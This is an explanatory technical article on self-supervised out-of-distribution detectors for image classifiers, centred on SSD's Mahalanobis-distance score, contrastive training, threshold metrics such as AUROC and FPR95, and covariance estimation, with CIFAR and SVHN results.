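# Self-supervised outlier scores for inputs far from the training data, and how their thresholds are set

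## Inputs far from the training data, and what a detector must decide

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model does not resemble the model's training data. Statisticians have studied outliers since at least 1969, but *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017. One approach to the task is a self-supervised outlier detector, which learns from unlabelled examples how to describe an input as a list of numbers. It uses those numbers to score how far the input lies from the training data, and flags the input if the score is above a threshold.

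A standard test case uses two collections of small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 contains ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and then gave it house numbers. On new CIFAR-10 pictures, its average confidence in its top answer was 94.9%, which is reasonable for a classifier that errs on about 9% of them. On the house numbers, where all ten answers are wrong, its average confidence was still 80.0%.

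Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A classifier computes one raw output $f_k$ for each of its $K$ classes and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

A classifier's probabilities must add up to one across the known classes, with no option for "none of these". As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the exponential in the softmax also magnifies small differences between raw outputs. With ten classes, a raw output that exceeds each of the other nine by 3 gets a probability of 69%, and a difference of 5 gives 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

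Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every raw output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays inside a single region. The gap between the largest raw output and the others then grows linearly with $\alpha$, and the confidence tends to 100%. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the network.

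Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not strictly cover photographs, but classifiers can also be overconfident on noise within that range. The same researchers scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The classifier remained more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that an extra output class can prevent high confidence far from the data, because it comes to dominate the original classes there. This remedy changes the classifier, whereas a detector checks the inputs and leaves the classifier unchanged.

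### Terms

In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other source. Most models rely on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that every input they receive in use will be in-distribution. In their example, the assumption fails when a user uploads a selfie to a food classifier.

"Some other source" is a loose definition. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal one in earlier work and proposed their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of nearly 40 detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if the regions that hold nearly all of its probability hold almost none of the training distribution's. By this definition, photographs of cars are OOD for a training set of labelled animal photographs. The definition applies to whole distributions, though, while a detector has to judge inputs one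 at a time.

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. For a useful detector, inputs with similar content should receive similar vectors. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on a task whose answers come from the data themselves, with no human labels. In one common version, a program makes two altered copies of every photograph by cropping and recolouring it, and the encoder learns to give copies of the same photograph similar vectors and different photographs dissimilar ones. Researchers hope that an encoder trained this way picks up the content typical of the training data, so that an input without that content receives a vector far from those of the training data, but the training task doesn't guarantee this.

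### Changes of appearance and changes of content

An input can differ from the training data in appearance or content. Researchers call a change in appearance, such as different lighting, style or camera quality, a covariate shift, and the arrival of a new class a semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. For a vision system trained without images of bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift. At night, the same system may receive images of only familiar objects, but the change in lighting could still lower its accuracy.

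By the usual definition, a detector should flag changes of content but not changes of appearance. A blurry dog is still a dog, as Zhang and colleagues put it, and the classifier should recognise it as one. *COOkeD* (2025) likewise counts inputs with a changed appearance as in-distribution. But this is a convention about image classifiers, and it doesn't always apply. Yang and colleagues allow that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, a model may be meant to predict only on inputs exactly like its training data, and should then also refuse inputs whose appearance has changed. They also list adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that a model misjudges them) under changes of appearance. Anyone who uses an outlier detector to screen for these therefore needs it to flag inputs that it should accept under the usual definition.

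In practice, detectors do not separate new content from changes in appearance. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), methods meant to detect new content have mostly relied on changes in appearance. They perform well when test inputs look very different from the training data, but much worse when the inputs differ mainly in content or show familiar objects in an unfamiliar style.

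Benchmarks separate far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from near ones. Far OOD inputs differ plainly from the training data, usually in appearance as well as content, while near OOD inputs resemble the training data and differ mainly in content. For a detector trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenes as far OOD, and two other collections of everyday objects, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as near OOD. Near OOD classes can be very similar to training classes. For example, most benchmarks count the CIFAR-100 class "pickup truck" as OOD, although CIFAR-10 has the classes "automobile" and "truck".

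The near and far labels also don't always reflect differences in meaning. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, the OOD sets in the same benchmark could not be sorted by meaning, so they were sorted by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by definition.

### A score and a threshold

A detector combines an outlier score $S(x)$, which is higher the less an input $x$ resembles the training data, with a threshold $\lambda$, and flags $x$ if $S(x) > \lambda$. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace both parts to gaps in the 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to "deviate markedly" from the rest. The definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much deviation counts as marked. A good score does not determine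 the threshold, which is often set at a percentile of the scores on in-distribution data, and no threshold can correct a score that ranks inputs badly.

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 benign inputs, meaning in-distribution inputs that it should accept, and 100 OOD inputs. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Benign inputs flagged (of 1,000) | False-flag rate | OOD inputs missed (of 100) | Miss rate |
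|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1% | 70 | 70% |
| 30 | 50 | 5% | 40 | 40% |
| 20 | 200 | 20% | 10 | 10% |
| 15 | 320 | 32% | 5 | 5% |

The false-flag rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false flags. Neither rate depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. At a threshold of 30, the detector raises 110 flags, of which 60 are correct. With only 10 OOD inputs alongside the 1,000 benign ones, and the same two rates, it would raise 56 flags, of which only 6 would be correct.

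To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which the two error rates trace as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. The example has 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 such pairs, and if the OOD input scores higher in 91,000 of them, the AUROC is 91%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure well below that means the score tends to rank in-distribution inputs above OOD ones.

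By this measure, a classifier's confidence is more useful than the house-number case suggests. With low confidence as the outlier score, the classifier of Hein and colleagues separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 85.0%. Its 80% confidence on house numbers is far too high as a probability, but it is usually lower than its confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures. Although the house numbers are far OOD, they were no easier to detect than the near OOD pictures of CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 85.6%. *RankOOD* (2025) gives more recent figures for plain confidence on near OOD inputs, which are 88.0% with CIFAR-10 as training data, 80.3% with CIFAR-100 and 83.3% with a 200-class part of ImageNet. Any detector that doesn't use labels has to be compared with this baseline.

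The other common figure is FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". It is easy to misread because much of the literature counts in-distribution inputs as "positives", so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) follow this usage in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They report that their method cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of data sets, and both figures are miss rates. The threshold fixed the share of in-distribution inputs flagged at 5% before and after. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021), which introduced the self-supervised detector of that name, counts in the same way.

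Security writing usually does the reverse, calling an alarm a positive and an alarm about something harmless a false positive. Some work on OOD detection follows this usage. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines FPR95 as the chance that a benign input raises a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. In the table above, the same detector has an FPR95 of 40% under the first convention, which uses the row with a threshold of 30, and 32% under the second, which uses the row with a threshold of 15. Usage can differ even between papers that share an author, since Jingkang Yang worked on both the survey by Yang and colleagues, which counts normal inputs as positive, and the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which counts OOD inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel note, however, that swapping which class is called positive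 doesn't change the AUROC if one also reverses the sign of the score.

From here on, "false-flag rate" and "miss rate" have the meanings given with the table. FPR95 is the miss rate when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

### Detectors without labels, and why the early ones failed on images

The main reason to do without labels is that detailed labels can be expensive, whereas unlabelled data are plentiful. Examples of the outliers a system will later meet may not exist at all. Detectors trained on labelled classes also depend on how fine the labels are. When Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two or five groups, existing supervised detectors performed significantly worse. Labels can still help where they exist. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) scored inputs by their distance to the nearest training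 examples in feature space, and the results were usually better when the encoder had been trained with labels.

Earlier label-free detectors mostly followed one of two ideas, the first of which was reconstruction. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code, and the outlier score is the error in the rebuilt version. Salehi and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the network will rebuild new normal inputs about as well as its training inputs, and abnormal inputs worse. Both assumptions can fail. A perfect copy shifted by a single pixel already produces a large error, and a network that has learned to rebuild complicated photographs may also rebuild simpler pictures of another kind well.

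The second idea was to train a generative model, which learns to assign a probability density to every possible input, and to treat inputs with low density as outliers. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed that such a model can assign higher density to images unlike its training data than to new images similar to it. This was surprising because low density sounds almost like the definition of an outlier. They trained Glow, a model that computes densities exactly, on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per dimension it needed to encode new images, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images took an average of 3.464 bits per dimension, while images of house numbers took only 2.389. An image of this size has 3,072 dimensions, so the average house number took about 3,300 fewer bits in total.

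Two other families of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, gave the same ordering. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model. Roughly, images that vary less around a similar average can fall in the middle of the model's high-density region even though no training image looks like them. Hendrycks and colleagues, a separate group, also observed that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

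Sehwag and colleagues compared both ideas with their own detector. All the detectors were trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, and the figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Detector | House numbers (far OOD) | CIFAR-100 (near OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2.5 | 51.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.4 | 52.8 |
| PixelCNN++ (density) | 15.8 | 52.4 |
| Deep-SVDD (one-class) | 14.5 | 52.1 |
| SSD | 99.6 | 90.6 |

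Deep-SVDD trains a network to map all normal inputs close to one central point and uses the distance from that point as the score. Its weakness, according to Salehi and colleagues, is that after long training the network may map every input there, normal or not.

The autoencoder's 2.5% is far worse than guessing. In about 39 out of 40 pairs, it scored the house number as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 picture. Reversing the sign of the score would give 97.5%, but choosing to do so would require knowing in advance that the outliers will be house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the same score is close to chance with either sign. SSD also uses distance from the training data, but measures it between the feature vectors of a self-supervised encoder. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it.

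## How a distance score is computed from unlabelled data

SSD first trains its encoder, then summarises the feature vectors of the training images by their mean and covariance. The second step takes only a few lines of linear algebra, but whether it gives a useful score depends largely on the encoder's features.

### Contrastive training

SSD trains with SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR adds a blur to the cropping and recolouring already described. Each training step uses two altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch of $N$. Each view's partner is the other view of the same image, and its negatives are the $2(N-1)$ views of the other images in the batch.

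The alterations determine what the encoder has to learn. Crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues observed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. If cropping were the only alteration, an encoder could match crops by colour and learn little about the objects. Distorting the colours as well keeps the encoder from relying on them.

A small extra network, the projection head, turns the encoder's feature vector for each view into a shorter one (128 numbers by default in SimCLR), which the program rescales to length 1. If $u_i$ is the result for view $i$, the loss for that view is

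$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

Here $j$ is the partner of $i$, and $k$ runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch, including the partner. The product $u_i \cdot u_k$ is the cosine similarity of two views, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction is a softmax probability, as in a classifier whose classes are the other views and whose correct class is the partner. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. Training minimises its average over all $2N$ views.

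Suppose a batch contains two images, one of a dog and one of a truck, and $\tau$ is 0.5. One view of the dog might compare with the other three views as follows.

| Compared with | Similarity | Similarity / 0.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's other view | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.05 |
| The truck's first view | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| The truck's second view | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.67 |

The exponentials add up to 7.94, so the loss for this view is $-\log(6.05/7.94) = 0.27$. If the similarity to the partner were only 0.3, the loss would be 0.71. The loss for the dog's other view would be 0.26 if its similarities were 0.9, 0.0 and −0.1, and the image's average loss would then be about 0.27. Training adjusts the encoder and the projection head to lower the average loss.

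The temperature strongly affects outlier detection. When Sehwag and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.5, SSD's AUROC rose from 66.7% to 89.5%. The loss formula may explain this. At a temperature of 0.001, a single negative whose similarity exceeds the partner's by 0.01 produces a loss of about 10, while one whose similarity is 0.01 lower than the partner's produces a loss of 0.00005. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on whether the partner is the nearest view and hardly at all on where the other views lie, whereas a distance score relies on the arrangement of all the features.

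The best temperature for detection may also differ from the best one for classification. In the ImageNet experiments of Chen and colleagues, a linear classifier on the learned features was most accurate (64.4%) at a temperature of 0.1, and its accuracy fell to 60.7% at 0.5. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups used different data.

Training length, batch size and the amount of training data also affected SSD's AUROC. Larger batches and longer training both expose each view to more negatives. In SimCLR, large batches clearly outperformed small ones after 100 passes through the data, but the advantage shrank or disappeared with more passes, so longer training can partly make up for a small batch. A shortage of data is harder to make up for, because the second stage of SSD also needs many examples.

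### Which features to keep

SimCLR discards the projection head after training and keeps the encoder. The loss applies to the head's output, but a linear classifier was more than 10 percentage points more accurate on the encoder's features than on that output. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training task, which rewards the head for removing any information that differs between two views of an image.

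To check this, they added rotations and noise to the alterations used in training, then trained small networks to identify from the features how an image had been altered. Networks using the encoder's features distinguished noisy images from originals with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for those using the head's output, where guessing gives 50%. For rotation, the accuracies were 67.6% and 25.6%, where guessing gives 25%.

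The encoder's features contain a good deal of information about an image's appearance. This could help a detector that uses them to detect deliberately altered images, but it could also raise the score of a familiar object in an unfamiliar style.

### From features to a score

SSD passes each of the $n$ training images through the encoder and divides the resulting vector by its length. If $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are these normalised feature vectors, their mean and covariance are

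$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$$

The covariance $\Sigma$ is a square table with one row and one column for each feature. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how much each pair of features varies together. A new input $x$ with normalised feature vector $z$ receives the score

$$s(x) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

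This is the squared Mahalanobis distance between $z$ and $\mu$. Taking the square root would not change the order of the scores, so it would not change the AUROC.

The ResNet-50 version of the encoder produces 2,048 features, so its covariance table has about 2.1 million distinct entries. SSD has to estimate these from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which is one source of error. But according to the code page of Sehwag and colleagues, the most likely reason for poor results is forgetting to rescale the pixel values of test images in the same way as in training.

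### The score along each direction

The formula is easier to understand in a different set of axes. Every covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$, its eigenvectors, along which the training features are uncorrelated. The variance along $v_i$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Inverting the matrix leaves these directions as they are and replaces each $\lambda_i$ with $1/\lambda_i$, so the score becomes a sum:

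$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\left(v_i^\top (z-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Each term is the squared distance from the mean along one direction, divided by the training data's variance in that direction. This equals the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose the training data has two features, with a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 horizontally and 0.04 vertically, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and scores $2^2/4 = 1$. The point (0, 0.8) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away and scores $0.8^2/0.04 = 16$. Its score is higher because training points often lie 2 units from the mean horizontally but almost never 0.8 units from it vertically.

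The average score of the training data equals the number of features if $\Sigma$ has an inverse. The number of features is 2 in the example and 2,048 for a ResNet-50, so a score of 2,000 is ordinary for a ResNet-50.

Sehwag and colleagues measured how well each eigenvector alone separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and found that the directions with the highest variance separated them least. These directions dominate ordinary Euclidean distance, because it gives every direction the same weight per unit of length. Dividing the squared distance along each direction by the variance in that direction removes this bias.

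### One cluster or several

A single mean can be a poor summary of the training data. Suppose each input is represented by one number, and the training data form two equal groups centred on −5 and 5, each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26. A new input at 0 gets a score of 0, the lowest possible, even though hardly any training examples lie near it.

SSD therefore has a more general form, which divides the training features into clusters, computes a mean $\mu_m$ and covariance $\Sigma_m$ for each cluster $m$, and takes the smallest distance:

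$$s(x) = \min_m\ (z-\mu_m)^\top \Sigma_m^{-1} (z-\mu_m)$$

With two clusters, the input at 0 would score 25. Although CIFAR-10 has ten classes, Sehwag and colleagues got their best results with one cluster when they used features from the encoder's last layer.

There are at least two plausible reasons. First, the centres of ten clusters can differ in at most nine directions. They coincide in at least 2,039 other directions of a ResNet-50's features, so merging the clusters loses no information about their centres there. The problem in the one-dimensional example still arises, but it affects only a small part of the sum. Second, ten equal clusters would leave 5,000 images for estimating each covariance, or about 2.4 per feature, compared with about 24 for a single cluster.

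A theoretical result also makes one cluster less surprising. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (Betser, Gofer and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with the InfoNCE loss, of which NT-Xent is a form, tends to make features approximately Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution fully described by its mean and covariance. More exactly, the distribution of the features along any fixed number of directions approaches a Gaussian as the total number of features grows. The proof assumes that the similarity between partners stops improving at some level while the features continue to spread out, and that the feature vectors have nearly equal lengths. Classes may still form separate clusters within the overall distribution. In experiments with the same network on CIFAR-10, Betser and colleagues found that features were nearly Gaussian after contrastive training but clearly non-Gaussian after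 training with labels.

However, the same theory implies that SSD would be useless in the ideal case, where the normalised features spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. Their mean is then zero and their variance is $1/d$ in every direction, so the score of any vector of length 1 is exactly $d$. An image of a house number would get the same score as a training image. SSD can work only because real features vary much less in some directions than in others. It also helps that SSD uses the features from before the projection head, while the loss spreads out the head's output. *No Shifted Augmentations* (Yousef, 2023) similarly argues that an even spread makes outliers hard to isolate when the training data has a single class.

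A mean and a covariance also leave out much about how the features are distributed. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) proves that matching the mean and covariance of an ideal distribution doesn't control how evenly the features spread out, as measured by the InfoNCE loss.

### Too few examples for the number of features

The score uses estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and these fit the training data better than they fit anything else. For Gaussian data with $d$ features and $n$ training examples, the training examples have an average score of $d$, but new examples from the very same distribution have an expected score of

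$$\frac{d\,(n+1)}{n-d-2}$$

With 2,000 features and 5,000 training examples, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 3,340 for new in-distribution inputs, compared with 2,000 for the training data. With 50,000 examples, the average for new inputs falls to about 2,080. So new in-distribution inputs can look like outliers simply because they weren't in the training set.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated this situation in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. They concluded that with 2,000 features and 5,000 examples, an outlier would stand out only if its distance exceeded 62 (a score of about 3,800). With 20,000 examples, a distance of 50 (a score of 2,500) was enough. They argue that a shortage of examples makes the method ineffective for near OOD inputs.

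Their figures support a weaker conclusion. In one simulation, they shifted the out-of-distribution points by 8 units and compared their distances with those of new in-distribution points. The t-statistic rose from 39 with 5,000 training examples to 154 with 50,000. But they generated as many test points as training points, and a t-statistic grows with the number of test points even if the detector is no better. The gap between the two groups grew only from about 0.78 to 0.97 standard deviations. If the scores are bell-shaped, that is a rise in AUROC from about 71% to 75%.

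Even the exact mean and covariance would give only about 76%. A shift of 8 units raises the average score by 64, but the scores of in-distribution points already have a standard deviation of 63 because they sum random variation from 2,000 directions. The number of features therefore limits detection more than the number of examples does in this simulation.

The shortage does far more damage when $n$ is close to $d$. In another simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues used two classes with 1,000 examples each, again with 2,000 features, and estimated a single covariance for both. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was about 50%. The local outlier factor, an older method that compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis score performed nearly as well as the local outlier factor.

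### Directions with almost no variance

A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is called singular and has no inverse. This always happens when there are fewer examples than features, and it can happen even with plenty of examples if one feature is constant or an exact combination of others. A nearly singular matrix has an inverse, but using it can make small deviations raise the score a lot. If the variance along some direction is 0.000001, a deviation of just 0.01 adds 100 to the score. That deviation might indicate a real outlier or only reflect which images happened to be in the training set.

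Contrastive training offers some protection. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows that for Gaussian features and very large batches, the InfoNCE loss contains the term

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(\Sigma + \varepsilon I)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \varepsilon I$, so the loss rises as the variance in any direction falls. But $\varepsilon$ limits the effect. For vectors of length 1, it works out to be equal to the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, shrinking a variance from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the loss by only about 0.002, while it multiplies the weight of that direction in the Mahalanobis score by 100. The term also applies to the projection head's output, and SSD scores the features before it.

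The usual repair is therefore to change the estimate of the covariance. One can add a small constant to every eigenvalue, which statisticians call regularisation, or pull all eigenvalues towards their average, which they call shrinkage:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar{\lambda}\,I$$

Here $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average eigenvalue and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The directions stay the same, and no variance can be zero as long as $\alpha$ is above 0 and the data vary at all. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ automatically. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) uses this method for a detector of this kind and describes the choice of $\alpha$ as a balance between bias and variance that accounts for the numbers of examples and features.

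Shrinkage mostly reduces the influence of low-variance directions, so too much of it will remove any evidence about outliers that those directions contain. In the two-dimensional example, where the average variance is 2.02, setting $\alpha = 0.05$ changes the variances from 4 and 0.04 to 3.90 and 0.139. The point (2, 0) still scores about 1, but the score of (0, 0.8) falls from 16 to 4.6. A pseudo-inverse, another common workaround, drops the zero-variance directions altogether, so the score would not detect an input that differs from the training data only in those directions.

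A detector for labelled data can also measure distance more crudely, by using one covariance for all classes, by ignoring the correlations between features and keeping only the variances, or by using Euclidean distance. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these options on the features of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Distance to the nearest class mean | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
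|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 89.3 | 85.9 |
| Mahalanobis, one shared covariance | 91.1 | 78.2 |
| Variances only | 86.6 | 86.3 |
| Euclidean | 93.0 | 87.4 |

Euclidean distance was the best of the four on both sets. On a second network, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, it was the worst, with 75.2% against 85.9% for the distance that uses only variances. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that none of these distances is best in general. Their table shows that dividing by the variance doesn't always improve the score, but it doesn't show how SSD's own features would behave, because their networks learned from labels.

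### Features that are not Gaussian

One can compute a Mahalanobis distance for any data, but it summarises them well only if they are roughly Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines where this fails, comparing ImageNet classifiers that have similar accuracy but differ widely at detecting outliers. The FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score was 31.3% for one network and 58.2% for another.

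The lengths of the feature vectors explained much of the difference between the two networks. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, these lengths should be nearly equal. They were roughly equal in the better network but varied widely in the worse one, both between and within classes. Inputs with long feature vectors tended to be far from every class mean, and inputs with short ones tended to be close, whether or not they were OOD. Images of a single colour should be very easy to reject, but they produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the detector often accepted them.

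Dividing each feature vector by its length removes this source of error. Müller and Hein applied the change to 44 networks and found significant and consistent improvements. It also made the class variances more alike. Their measure of how far each class departs from the shared covariance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for the worse network and stayed at 0.05 for the better one, where it was already low. SSD avoids this error because it normalises its features, both through the loss in training and again before scoring.

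Full normalisation isn't always best, though. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, replace $z$ with $z/\|z\|^\beta$, so that $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives it a length of 1. The best value varied with the network and the data. They choose $\beta$ without OOD examples, using a measure of the in-distribution features that combines the number of directions in which the data vary locally with how quickly the variance within classes falls from one eigenvector to the next. This choice typically did better than fixing $\beta$ at 0 or 1. However, the measure uses class labels, so a label-free detector such as SSD would need a substitute for them, such as clusters.

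### Why the distance works

Explanations of the Mahalanobis score usually start from classifiers. Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the score for trained networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They start from the known fact that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax. They suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore follow such Gaussians. If so, the distance to the nearest class mean measures, apart from constants, how low an input's probability density is under the best-fitting class.

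Gaussian classes imply a softmax, but the argument needs the converse, which doesn't hold. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) start from this weakness in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* They point out that a classifier's features tend to fan out from the origin, with a different orientation for each class, which a shared covariance cannot describe. They then look for another explanation of why the score works well in practice.

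One test computed the score by summing over only some of the eigenvectors, using a classifier with 512 features trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution inputs. The nine eigenvectors with the largest variance account for about 70% of the total.

| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Nearest class mean, all 512 directions | 93.92 |
| Nearest class mean, directions 1–9 | 88.09 |
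| Nearest class mean, directions 10–512 | 94.05 |
| One overall mean, all 512 directions | 93.92 |
| One overall mean, directions 10–512 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.33 |

Leaving out the nine strongest directions made no difference to detection. In a closely related analysis of classification, which did not subtract the class means, a simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with the first nine directions, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% with the remaining 503. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the score works because of information that the network hardly uses for classification. The two versions with a single overall mean support this, since they ignore the classes and do just as well. SSD's one-cluster score has the same form.

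This is strong evidence against reading the score as a kind of classification confidence. It is weaker evidence against reading it as a measure of density, because the version with one overall mean is the log density of a Gaussian, apart from constants. It also doesn't show that the high-variance directions are useless, as they reach 88.09% on their own. A more modest explanation that fits all the figures is that training images differ in a few main respects and are nearly alike in hundreds of others, and an unfamiliar image need not share those regularities. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that images of house numbers and adversarial examples both vary more than CIFAR-10 pictures along the low-variance directions.

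House numbers are far OOD, and *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the plain distance often fails on near OOD inputs. But the per-direction result for SSD, obtained on CIFAR-100 with an encoder trained without labels, agrees with the critique. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features for Anomaly Detection* (2020) also agrees with it. That paper fitted a single Gaussian to the features of ImageNet classifiers and found that the directions in which normal images vary little were the crucial ones for recognising abnormal images.

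The pattern does not hold for every network. Janiak and colleagues repeated the exercise on a range of recent image networks, keeping either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance directions. One network detected OOD inputs best with mainly the low-variance directions, as the critique predicts. Some came close to their best result with only a few of the high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions. Anyone who shrinks the covariance or drops directions therefore has to check the effect on the encoder they are using. The encoder's classification accuracy is a poor guide to its OOD detection, since networks more than 10 percentage points more accurate than others were often no better at detection.

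## Other self-supervised scores, and how well they separate unfamiliar inputs

SSD's 2021 results are a useful baseline for later methods because its encoder was trained only on in-distribution images. The table compares how well SSD and an ordinary classifier's confidence separated the two CIFAR datasets from each other and from images of house numbers. All figures are percentages from Sehwag and colleagues.

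| Training data | OOD inputs | SSD, AUROC | SSD, FPR95 | Classifier confidence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.6 | 2.0 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 50.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 94.9 | 20.9 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 89.4 | 78.0 |

SSD trained on CIFAR-10 separates CIFAR-100 pictures with an AUROC of 90.6%, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, it misses half of the CIFAR-100 pictures. With the roles reversed, its AUROC falls to 69.6%, it misses almost nine in ten CIFAR-10 pictures, and plain confidence ranks the inputs better. SSD's advantage was therefore mostly on far OOD inputs. The AUROC probably falls because CIFAR-100's hundred classes are more varied and spread over more of the feature space, so a picture of a cat or a truck can easily land among them.

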